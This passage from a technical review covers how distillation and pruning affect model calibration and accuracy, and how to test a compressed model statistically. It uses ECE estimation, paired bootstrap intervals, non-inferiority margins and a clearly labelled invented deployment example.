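Dividing the counts by their sum gives the target for the next pass. With $\gamma=0.95$, the sum settles at 20, so each new prediction has a weight of 5%. If the target for "cat" is 0.80 and the network now predicts 0.60, the new target is 0.79. The method doesn't soften the predictions, so it has no built-in drift like the one in the toy case.

Adelöw and colleagues describe the targets as independent of the labels after the start. But with their usual ResNet settings, the starting count still makes up about 81% of the target after 50 passes and 23% after 100, and falls to 0.2% only at the end of the 200 passes. They also treat each prediction as independent evidence about the image, although the same network makes all the predictions and trains on targets built from its earlier predictions. Late in training, a mistake repeated for twenty passes would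 supply 64% of the target.

The method still improved both calibration and accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of a DenseNet-169, another convolutional image network, fell from 19.3% with ordinary training to 7.7%. Two earlier self-distillation methods each had an ECE of about 12.4%. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a student distilled from an ensemble of three networks.

A comparison on a smaller network, WideResNet-40-1, shows how much calibration depends on the settings. Its results for temperature scaling, label smoothing and ordinary distillation come from an earlier paper.

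| Training on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.0 | 11.2 |
| Labels, then temperature scaling | 70.0 | 2.6 |
| Label smoothing | 70.1 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary distillation | 69.6 | 15.2 |
| New method, $\gamma=0.97$, starting count 2,000 | 72.3 | 0.9 |
| New method, $\gamma=0.96$, starting count 3,000 | 72.6 | 3.3 |
| New method, $\gamma=0.95$, starting count 4,000 | 72.8 | 7.1 |

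The most accurate version had the highest ECE of the three. The method therefore still needs held-out data, but for choosing $\gamma$ and the starting count instead of fitting a temperature. The researchers report an ECE as low as 1.33% for a ResNet-50, but this is the best of many combinations on the validation set, so it is probably a little optimistic. On a different network, the same combination gave the 0.9% in the table, so the result wasn't just luck.

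For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the new method also had the lowest ECE at all five levels of image corruption, and its advantage over the other self-distillation methods and ordinary training grew as corruption became more severe. The comparison under corruption doesn't include temperature scaling. Adelöw and colleagues also don't apply temperature scaling to their own networks, which would show how much of the benefit remains once every method has had this simple correction.

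### Iterative pruning with self-distillation

Sander and colleagues repeatedly self-distilled a model while pruning it. They started with OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions. In every round they removed the neurons with the smallest weights from the model's feed-forward layers, then retrained it on the training questions. They trained one version on the correct answers and another, without labels, on the probabilities of the original, unpruned model.

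Every round used the same teacher, so errors could not build up from one teacher to the next. The loss also divided both models' logits by the temperature, which produces no drift in the toy case. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average entropy of the answers.

| Share of model kept | Fine-tuned: training / test accuracy | Fine-tuned: entropy | Distilled: training / test accuracy | Distilled: entropy |
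|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71.7 / 74.7 | 0.54 | 71.7 / 74.7 | 0.54 |
| 91% | 98.1 / 70.5 | 0.37 | 72.1 / 69.7 | 0.64 |
| 81% | 99.0 / 63.9 | 0.35 | 71.9 / 63.7 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 98.7 / 57.9 | 0.42 | 71.7 / 59.8 | 0.68 |
| 61% | 96.7 / 48.1 | 0.59 | 70.5 / 52.0 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 89.8 / 36.5 | 1.01 | 65.7 / 39.0 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning at first made the model more certain, even as its accuracy on new questions fell. With distillation, entropy rose after the first round and then stayed nearly flat until about 60% of the model remained. Sander and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model is inappropriately confident and that confidence-based methods would therefore struggle to flag its mistakes.

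However, flat entropy does not necessarily mean that a model has stayed calibrated. The distilled model's test accuracy fell from 69.7% to 52.0% while its entropy hardly changed. To remain calibrated, it would have had to become much less confident.

The figures allow a rough check. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the answers, so it is at least $-\log p$ for the most probable answer. An average entropy of $H$ nats therefore implies an average confidence of at least $e^{-H}$. With 81% of the model kept, the fine-tuned version had an average confidence of at least 70% and an accuracy of 63.9%, so it was overconfident by at least 6 points. For the distilled version, the bound shows overconfidence only in the last row, by at least 2.7 points. If the entropies are in bits, all these bounds are higher, and the distilled version was already overconfident by at least 9 points with 61% of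 the model kept. The real gaps could be much larger, and only the ECE would show their size.

The contrast between the methods also depends on the amount of data. With a quarter of the training questions, fine-tuning raised entropy in every round, from 0.54 to 0.65 in the first and to 1.80 in the last. So fine-tuning on labels doesn't always lower entropy after pruning.

### The size and source of compression data

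The pruning in that experiment used only the weights and needed no compression data. Other methods need a small sample of inputs, and the sample's size and source can affect the results in different ways.

*BALF* (González-Martínez, 2025) compresses image models by replacing each layer's weights with two thinner matrices. It chooses the matrices to change the layer's outputs as little as possible on a sample of unlabelled images, with no retraining. About 256 images were often enough for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, using more than 1,000 to 2,000 helped little, though the number needed grew with the degree of compression and the size of the network. The choice of images hardly mattered if they came from the training set. Halving a ResNet-50's parameters lowered accuracy by 7.79 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 across three random samples.

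González-Martínez also drew the sample from shifted data and tested the compressed models on ordinary images. Some kinds of severe corruption lowered accuracy substantially, while others had little effect. Images from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of natural photographs, did no harm. These tests did not cover the reverse case, where the compression data is ordinary and the inputs in use are shifted. A developer worried about reliability would face that case more often, and it could give different results.

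For language models, the source of the sample can matter far more than the small differences between random samples suggest. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT. They always used 128 text sequences but took them from different sources. The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that the pruned model retained, averaged over eight runs.

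| Source of compression data | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mostly code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal parts of all four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

When the calibration sample was web text, a common default, the pruned model almost completely lost the ability to write code. The common-sense tests, which earlier studies relied on, would not have revealed this. SparseGPT uses the sample to estimate how each weight affects a layer's output, so it can discard weights that matter mainly for kinds of text the sample lacks. The choice of sample mattered less at lower sparsity. Averaged over the four abilities, the equal mixture's advantage over web text grew from 4.6 points with 30% of the weights removed to 18.8 points with 60% removed.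 The advantage was much smaller with Wanda than with SparseGPT.

Neither study measured confidence, so neither shows how compression data affect calibration. But the language-model results suggest a risk that using separate samples can't remove. If the recalibration set and the compression data both consist of general web text, they can have no examples in common and still leave out the same kinds of input. The developer would then fit the temperature on text where pruning did the least damage and apply it to code, where the pruned model fails almost every time.

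### An experiment on recalibration subsets

None of these studies varied only the recalibration subset from one round of self-distillation to the next, and it isn't clear that anyone has done so. The experiment would be affordable with a small ResNet on CIFAR-100. The researchers would train one teacher, set aside 2,500 labelled images, and run five rounds in which the corrected model becomes the next teacher. Only the images used to fit the temperature would differ:

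- the same 500 images in every round
- a new set of 500 in every round
- all 2,500 in every round
- no correction until the end, then all 2,500

New subsets use five times as many labels over the whole run as one reused subset, so any advantage they show could come from the extra labels. The condition with all 2,500 images in every round is needed to test for this. The researchers should keep everything else, including the random seeds, the same within each comparison, and repeat the experiment with many different draws of the 500 images. An accuracy estimate from one draw can easily be off by more than a percentage point, which may be as large as the effect.

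After each round, they would measure ECE on the images used for fitting and on a large test set that they use for nothing else. The toy case predicts that reused and new subsets will produce about the same test ECE, that using all 2,500 images will do slightly better, and that waiting until the end will do worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. If test ECE instead rises from round to round with the reused subset, the error is passing from teacher to student in a way that a single temperature doesn't correct.

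In a second version, the developer would also use the 500 images to choose the number of rounds and the softening temperature. Calibration should then appear to keep improving on the reused subset, without a matching improvement on the test set. Comparing the two versions would show whether repeated fitting or repeated selection causes the harm.

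## How to test a compressed model

Many of the studies above lack a comparison needed to explain why a compressed model became less reliable, such as an undistilled model of the student's size or a temperature-scaled baseline. A team testing its own model can plan these comparisons from the start. The protocol below is for classifiers with a fixed list of answers and needs some changes for generative models.

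### Models to compare

The team needs four models: the teacher, the distilled student, a model of the student's size trained on labels alone, and a pruned model that takes about as much compute to run as the student.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Student and teacher | What users lose or gain when the student replaces the teacher |
| Student and same-size model | The effect of distillation |
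| Same-size model and teacher | The effect of size, without distillation |
| Student and pruned model | Whether another kind of compression would do better |

The same-size model serves the same purpose as Du and colleagues' undistilled six-layer BERTs. It should have the same starting weights, labelled data, number of training passes and amount of tuning as the student, because a carelessly trained control makes distillation look better than it is. The team should measure running costs on the hardware it will use, since scattered zeros in a pruned network may not make it run faster.

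Each model needs to be trained with several random seeds. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering researchers, Krishnamachari (2026) suggests at least ten. That is feasible for BERT but often not for a model with billions of parameters. If the team can't run that many, it should report every run separately. Krishnamachari also warns against counting observations that aren't independent. For example, five seeds tested on 10,000 items do not provide 50,000 independent results. The seeds are the sample when the claim is about distillation as a method, while the test items are the sample when the decision is about one finished model. In the second case, the other seeds show how much results vary between training runs.

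The choice of compression data adds another source of random variation when a model is pruned or quantized. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five random samples from the same source of text. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method performed better depended on the sample. A team comparing a student with a pruned model should therefore repeat the pruning with several samples.

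### Separate data for each decision

Training, compression, recalibration, threshold-setting and testing should each use separate data, for the reasons given above about the different kinds of calibration set. The team also needs validation data for choosing settings and seeds. Temperature scaling changes every confidence value, so the team must fit the temperature before it sets a threshold.

Random splitting can put copies of the same message in both the training and test data, for example when one customer sends the same complaint three times. All messages from one customer should therefore go into the same set.

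When labels are scarce, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends cross-fitting instead of a fixed split. The team divides the held-out labels into, say, five parts, fits a temperature on four and measures calibration on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served once as test data. Each temperature is therefore tested only on items that were not used to fit it.

The team must also keep the shifted test data out of tuning. To prepare for a shift it can foresee, it should tune on one kind of unfamiliar data and test on another, as Kamath and colleagues did.

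### What to measure

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the model right? | Everything about confidence |
| Brier score or log loss | How good are the probabilities overall? | Whether calibration or ranking is at fault |
| ECE | Does confidence match accuracy? | Whether confidence separates right from wrong answers |
| Risk at fixed coverage | How many errors remain if the model abstains on a set share of inputs? | Whether the confidence values are accurate |
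| Agreement with the teacher | How much will behaviour change? | Whether the changes are improvements |

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the probability a model gives the correct class in a two-class task falls from 0.01 to 0.001, log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. Log loss is the better choice if extreme overconfidence is dangerous, but a few mislabelled test items can dominate it.

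Risk at fixed coverage allows a fair comparison of models whose confidence values differ. In deployment, however, the threshold usually stays fixed and coverage changes with the inputs, so the team should also report coverage and risk at the threshold it plans to use.

All these measurements should cover familiar data and shifts of increasing severity. The team can vary severity by altering the same test items by different amounts, for example by adding typing errors to 5%, 10% and 20% of the words. This shows where performance starts to fall, but it covers only one kind of shift. The team also needs data from a naturally different source, and a test on which any known shortcut fails. The teacher must score well above chance on these tests, or the student will have little robustness to lose. Testing on a mixture of familiar and shifted inputs can reveal ranking problems that separate tests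 miss.

The team should fit a separate temperature to each model, including the teacher, using only familiar data, and report confidence before and after temperature scaling. If scaling removes the student's extra ECE on familiar data, that problem is easy to fix. Any extra error that remains on shifted data would reach users, because the team won't have labels to refit the temperature for a shift it didn't foresee. Fitting the temperature on the shifted test set would hide this error.

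### Bias and noise in ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers with 80% confidence. It should get 40 right, but by chance it might get 37 or 43. ECE counts either result as a gap of 0.06, and because it ignores the sign of the gap, chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. For a bin with $n$ items and true accuracy $a$, the average gap from chance alone is about

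$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, sampling error biases the measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated model upward by 0.045 with 50 items per bin and by 0.014 with 500. The measured ECE also varies between samples, and with ten bins of 50 items it would usually lie somewhere between 0.02 and 0.07.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias differs between models, which matters when one is less accurate than the other. If a teacher is 95% accurate in every bin, a student is 80% accurate in every bin, and both are perfectly calibrated, their estimated ECEs with 50 items per bin would average about 0.025 and 0.045. The student would look much worse calibrated even though it is only less accurate.

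The bias also shrinks as real miscalibration grows. A bin of 50 items with a true gap of 0.10 shows an average gap of about 0.102. Small test sets therefore make well-calibrated models look worse but barely change the scores of poorly calibrated ones. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) confirmed this pattern in simulations based on real image classifiers. In a separate simulation, they needed more than 10,000 items to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

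The number of bins is a compromise. Wide bins can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Narrow bins contain fewer items, so their estimates are noisier. With $B$ bins and $N$ items, the error from cancellation shrinks roughly as $1/B$ and the error from noise grows as $\sqrt{B/N}$. Balancing the two suggests a number of bins proportional to the cube root of $N$, so a test set eight times larger would justify only twice as many bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) analyzes this choice formally for both equal-width and equal-mass bins.

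Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins. They also propose increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Using this "sweep" estimator to choose a recalibration method gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for seven of ten networks, compared with three for the usual 15 equal-width bins. The bin settings should be the same for every model and fixed before testing. Reporting results for several bin counts, as Guo and colleagues did, also helps show whether the ranking of models depends on the bin count.

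Debiased estimators subtract the part of the error that comes from chance. One version, which Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, build on, estimates the squared gap. Let $u_i$ be 1 minus the confidence if answer $i$ is right, and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. For a bin with $n$ items, the estimate is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2-\sum_i u_i^2}{n(n-1)}$$

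The second sum removes each item's product with itself, which is positive even for a calibrated model. The remaining products of different items average to zero if the model is calibrated.

Suppose a bin has 50 answers, each with a confidence of 0.80, and 45 are right. The ordinary gap is 0.10. Here $\sum u_i=5$ and $\sum u_i^2=5$, so the debiased estimate of the squared gap is $20/2450=0.0082$, which corresponds to a gap of 0.09. If 42 are right, the ordinary gap is 0.04, but the debiased estimate is −0.0011. A negative value means the observed gap is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. The complete estimate averages the squared gaps over all bins, weighted by bin size. It gives more weight to large gaps than ordinary ECE does, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

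A simulation is a more intuitive check. For each test item, the team draws "right" with a probability equal to the model's confidence and "wrong" otherwise, then computes ECE from these simulated results. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECE values expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. If the real ECE falls well inside this range, the test provides no evidence of miscalibration.

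### Paired intervals

Since all the models answer the same items, the team should compare them item by item. A paired bootstrap does this:

1. Store every model's probabilities for every test item.
2. Draw items at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set.
3. Compute the measure for both models on this sample and subtract.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval.

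Pairing the two models' results on each item reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy, because the difficulty of items that are hard for both models cancels out. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on 2,000 items, and on 6% of the items exactly one of them is right. The standard error of the difference is 0.55 points, compared with 0.95 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. If items come in groups, such as messages from the same customer, the team should resample whole groups.

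If the team fitted the temperature on separate data, it is part of the finished model and stays fixed in every resample. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) adds that a correction fitted on the test data by cross-validation needs refitting on each resample. Otherwise the interval leaves out the variation that comes from fitting the correction.

The bootstrap works well for averages like accuracy and the Brier score, but less well for ECE, because resampling adds a second round of chance error. In the example with 50 items per bin, the average ECE rises from 0.045 in the original sample to about 0.064 in the resamples, although the true value is zero. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error is small, and derived an interval that allows for this. Subtracting one model's ECE from another's cancels some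 of the bias, but not all of it if their accuracies differ. Basing the main comparison on the Brier score or log loss is therefore safer, with ECE used to help explain the result. ECE still needs an uncertainty estimate. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, gives bootstrap intervals for other measures but reports 15-bin ECE as a single number.

### Non-inferiority margins

Suppose a teacher gets 270 of 300 test items right and its student gets 261. The teacher alone is right on 21 items and the student alone on 12. The accuracy loss is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 6.7. A standard test would find "no significant difference", but the data are compatible with a loss of more than 6 points. A small enough test set can make almost any student look equivalent to its teacher.

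In a non-inferiority test, the team instead sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The student passes if the upper end of a 90% interval for the loss is below the margin. A student whose true loss equals the margin then has at most a 5% chance of passing. In the example, the upper end is about 6.1 points, so the student fails with a margin of 2 points.

The margin should come from the costs of the application. If a wrong answer costs £5 and the smaller model saves £0.05 per message, one extra percentage point of errors would cancel the saving, so the margin has to be below 1 point. Margins need particular care when error rates are small, because if the teacher's error rate is 2%, a margin of 2 points allows the student to make twice as many errors.

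A team that chooses the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the model passes, which makes the test much less convincing. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses this problem in clinical research. A recent example is *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which states that its 3-point margin was chosen after the data were seen. Its conclusions hold for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1 points, which is a narrow range.

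Singh audited 16 claims from method papers, model cards and software documentation that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and none released item-by-item results for the tasks in question. Singh proposes that such claims should state a margin, use a paired test, report the share of items on which exactly one model is right, compare the sample size with the size required, and release item-by-item results.

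The required number of items depends on that share, $p_d$, and on the margin $m$. For an 80% chance of passing a model with no real loss, it is about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}\approx\frac{6.2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

In 1,707 comparisons between quantized models and their originals, Singh found a median $p_d$ of 12%. At that rate, a test with a 2-point margin needs 1,855 items. Halving the margin quadruples that number. If the student is truly 1 point worse, the team also needs about four times as many items, because only 1 point of the 2-point margin remains. Students may differ from their teachers more or less often than quantized models differ from their originals, so the team should estimate $p_d$ on validation data.

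Singh presents the formula as suitable for a two-sided equivalence test, which also requires that the compressed model isn't better than the original by more than the margin. With the same number of items, a truly identical model has only a 60% chance of passing that test. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 39% more items. The one-sided test is usually enough for a deployment decision, because few teams would reject a compressed model for being more accurate than the original.

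A team can set margins for several measures. If the student must pass every test, the chance of wrongly accepting it stays within 5%, though a good student becomes more likely to fail a test by chance. If passing any one test is enough, the team needs a limit stricter than 5% for each test.

### An invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a large model to sort customers' messages. People can review 20% of the messages, so the model must answer the other 80%. The company has launched an app whose messages look different from the training data and make up a tenth of the total. The company tests four models on 4,000 familiar messages and 4,000 from the app. The Brier score is the simpler version, calculated from confidences after temperature scaling. All other figures are percentages.

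| | Teacher | Same size, labels only | Distilled student | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost, relative to teacher | 100 | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| **Familiar messages** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 92.0 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| ECE before / after scaling | 3.1 / 1.2 | 6.4 / 1.4 | 4.2 / 1.3 | 4.8 / 1.3 |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
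| Agreement with teacher | – | 90.5 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| **App messages** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 84.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| ECE before / after scaling | 6.3 / 4.0 | 11.8 / 7.6 | 10.2 / 7.1 | 8.0 / 5.1 |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 8.0 | 12.3 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Agreement with teacher | – | 83.0 | 86.0 | 89.0 |

The company set three margins before the test. The next table gives each model's loss compared with the teacher, in percentage points, with a 90% interval.

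| Margin | Distilled student | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar accuracy at most 2 points lower | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.6) |
| Familiar risk at most 1 point higher | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 0.3 (−0.2 to 0.8) |
| App risk at most 2 points higher | 3.5 (2.6 to 4.4) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |

Both models pass on familiar messages. Their accuracy losses are statistically significant (the intervals exclude zero) but small enough to accept. Temperature scaling brings every model's ECE close to what chance alone would produce with about 270 items in each of 15 bins.

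The student fails on messages from the app, where its risk is 3.5 points above the teacher's and its ECE is still 7.1% after scaling on familiar data. Distillation doesn't seem to be the cause, because the same-size model trained on labels did slightly worse. A larger student or more varied training data would be more promising than going back to training on labels alone.

A single test on the company's usual mixture of messages would probably have missed this. With a tenth of messages coming from the app, the student's risk would be only about 0.7 points above the teacher's.

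The company could send all app messages to the teacher and the rest to the student, at an average cost of 32.5. The pruned model passes every test at a cost of 27, so the company deploys it. Other seeds and compression samples gave similar results, so luck is a less likely explanation. The company still sends a random sample of messages to the teacher and reviewers because its tests covered only one unfamiliar source.

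### The Distillation Loss Statement

The Distillation Loss Statement that Wang proposes has eight fields. The table fills them in for the invented student.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Sorting customers' messages, with people reviewing 20% |
| Primary metric | Accuracy on familiar messages |
| Critical capabilities beyond that metric | Calibration and abstention, including on app messages |
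| Preservation targets | The teacher's probabilities |
| Stress distributions | 4,000 messages from the app |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Risk on app messages 3.5 points higher; other languages not tested |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | 0.8 points of accuracy on familiar messages, in return for a 75% lower cost |
| Deployment implication | Unsuitable for app messages |

The field for unmeasured losses is especially useful because without it, readers can't tell whether a developer found no loss or never looked for one. Wang sets no universal limits, arguing that an acceptable calibration error depends on the use. This leaves a loophole, since a developer can see the losses first and then call them all acceptable. Adding the acceptable margins and the date the team set them would close most of it.

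To show that current reporting is uneven, Wang lists 50 papers and the kind of evidence each provides. Retention evidence concerns task scores, size and speed, while loss evidence shows a difference between teacher and student beyond the main score. Wang classes DistilBERT as retention evidence and the study by Stanton and colleagues as evidence of loss in the predicted probabilities. But Wang states that the list isn't a systematic meta-analysis, and more than a third of its entries aren't distillation studies. The list shows that tools exist for measuring many kinds of loss, but it can't show what share of distillation papers don't report those losses.

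Wang argues that the effort spent on this reporting should match the risk, so a narrow, low-risk task may need only a short statement. Once a team has stored the models' probabilities, it can compute all the measures above without running the models again. Labelling shifted data and training control models over several seeds take the most resources. A small team that only needs to decide whether to deploy a particular student could skip the controls, but it would then be unable to say what caused any loss.

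The other objection is that developers can't examine a closed teacher, whose provider returns only text. Wang answers that they can still compare behaviour, for example by sampling several answers or testing when each model refuses. This is reasonable for checking whether the two models choose the same answers, but repeated sampling gives only a rough estimate of the teacher's probabilities. Developers can measure the student's own accuracy, calibration and risk without access to the teacher. The provider may also change a closed teacher without notice, so developers should save the teacher's answers with the date and model version.

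### Changes for generative models

Scoring a generative model requires extracting its answer from the text it writes. Singh changed only the extraction rule for one model, and its score on the GSM8K math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A student that formats its answers differently from its teacher could therefore appear to have lost an ability it still has. The team should use the same extraction rule for every model and check a sample of rejected answers by hand.

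Missing confidence values cause a similar problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models, excludes answers it can't parse from its ECE calculation and measures how often parsing succeeds. Both figures are necessary because a student's ECE can improve if it stops stating a confidence on hard questions, which removes those questions from the calculation.

The team should choose its main measure in advance from token probability, agreement between sampled replies, and stated confidence, because these can differ widely. If it measures agreement, it has to count replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as the same answer, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also warn that longer replies accumulate more log loss. If longer replies are also wrong more often, a measure that mostly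 reflects length can look like a good measure of uncertainty. Since students may write shorter or longer replies than their teachers, the team should also compare the models on replies of similar length.

If the team samples ten replies to each prompt, the bootstrap should resample prompts and keep their ten replies together. Singh's sample-size formula works only when each item is scored as right or wrong. For a graded score, such as a mark out of ten for a summary, the team can replace $p_d$ with the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on the same item.

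For agents, small errors in confidence at each step add up over a task, but Lin and colleagues show that calibrating each step isn't enough to calibrate confidence in the whole task. Suppose a task requires two steps to succeed, and each succeeds half the time. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the task. But if the steps always succeed or fail together, the task succeeds half the time, and if one succeeds only when the other fails, the task never succeeds.

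In one study, researchers asked agents at several checkpoints how likely they were to complete the task, and computed a separate expected calibration error (ECE) for each checkpoint. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, combining all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A team testing a distilled agent should include that baseline. It should also report how many tasks reach each checkpoint, because if the student gives up early on hard tasks, its later checkpoints will contain mostly easy ones.
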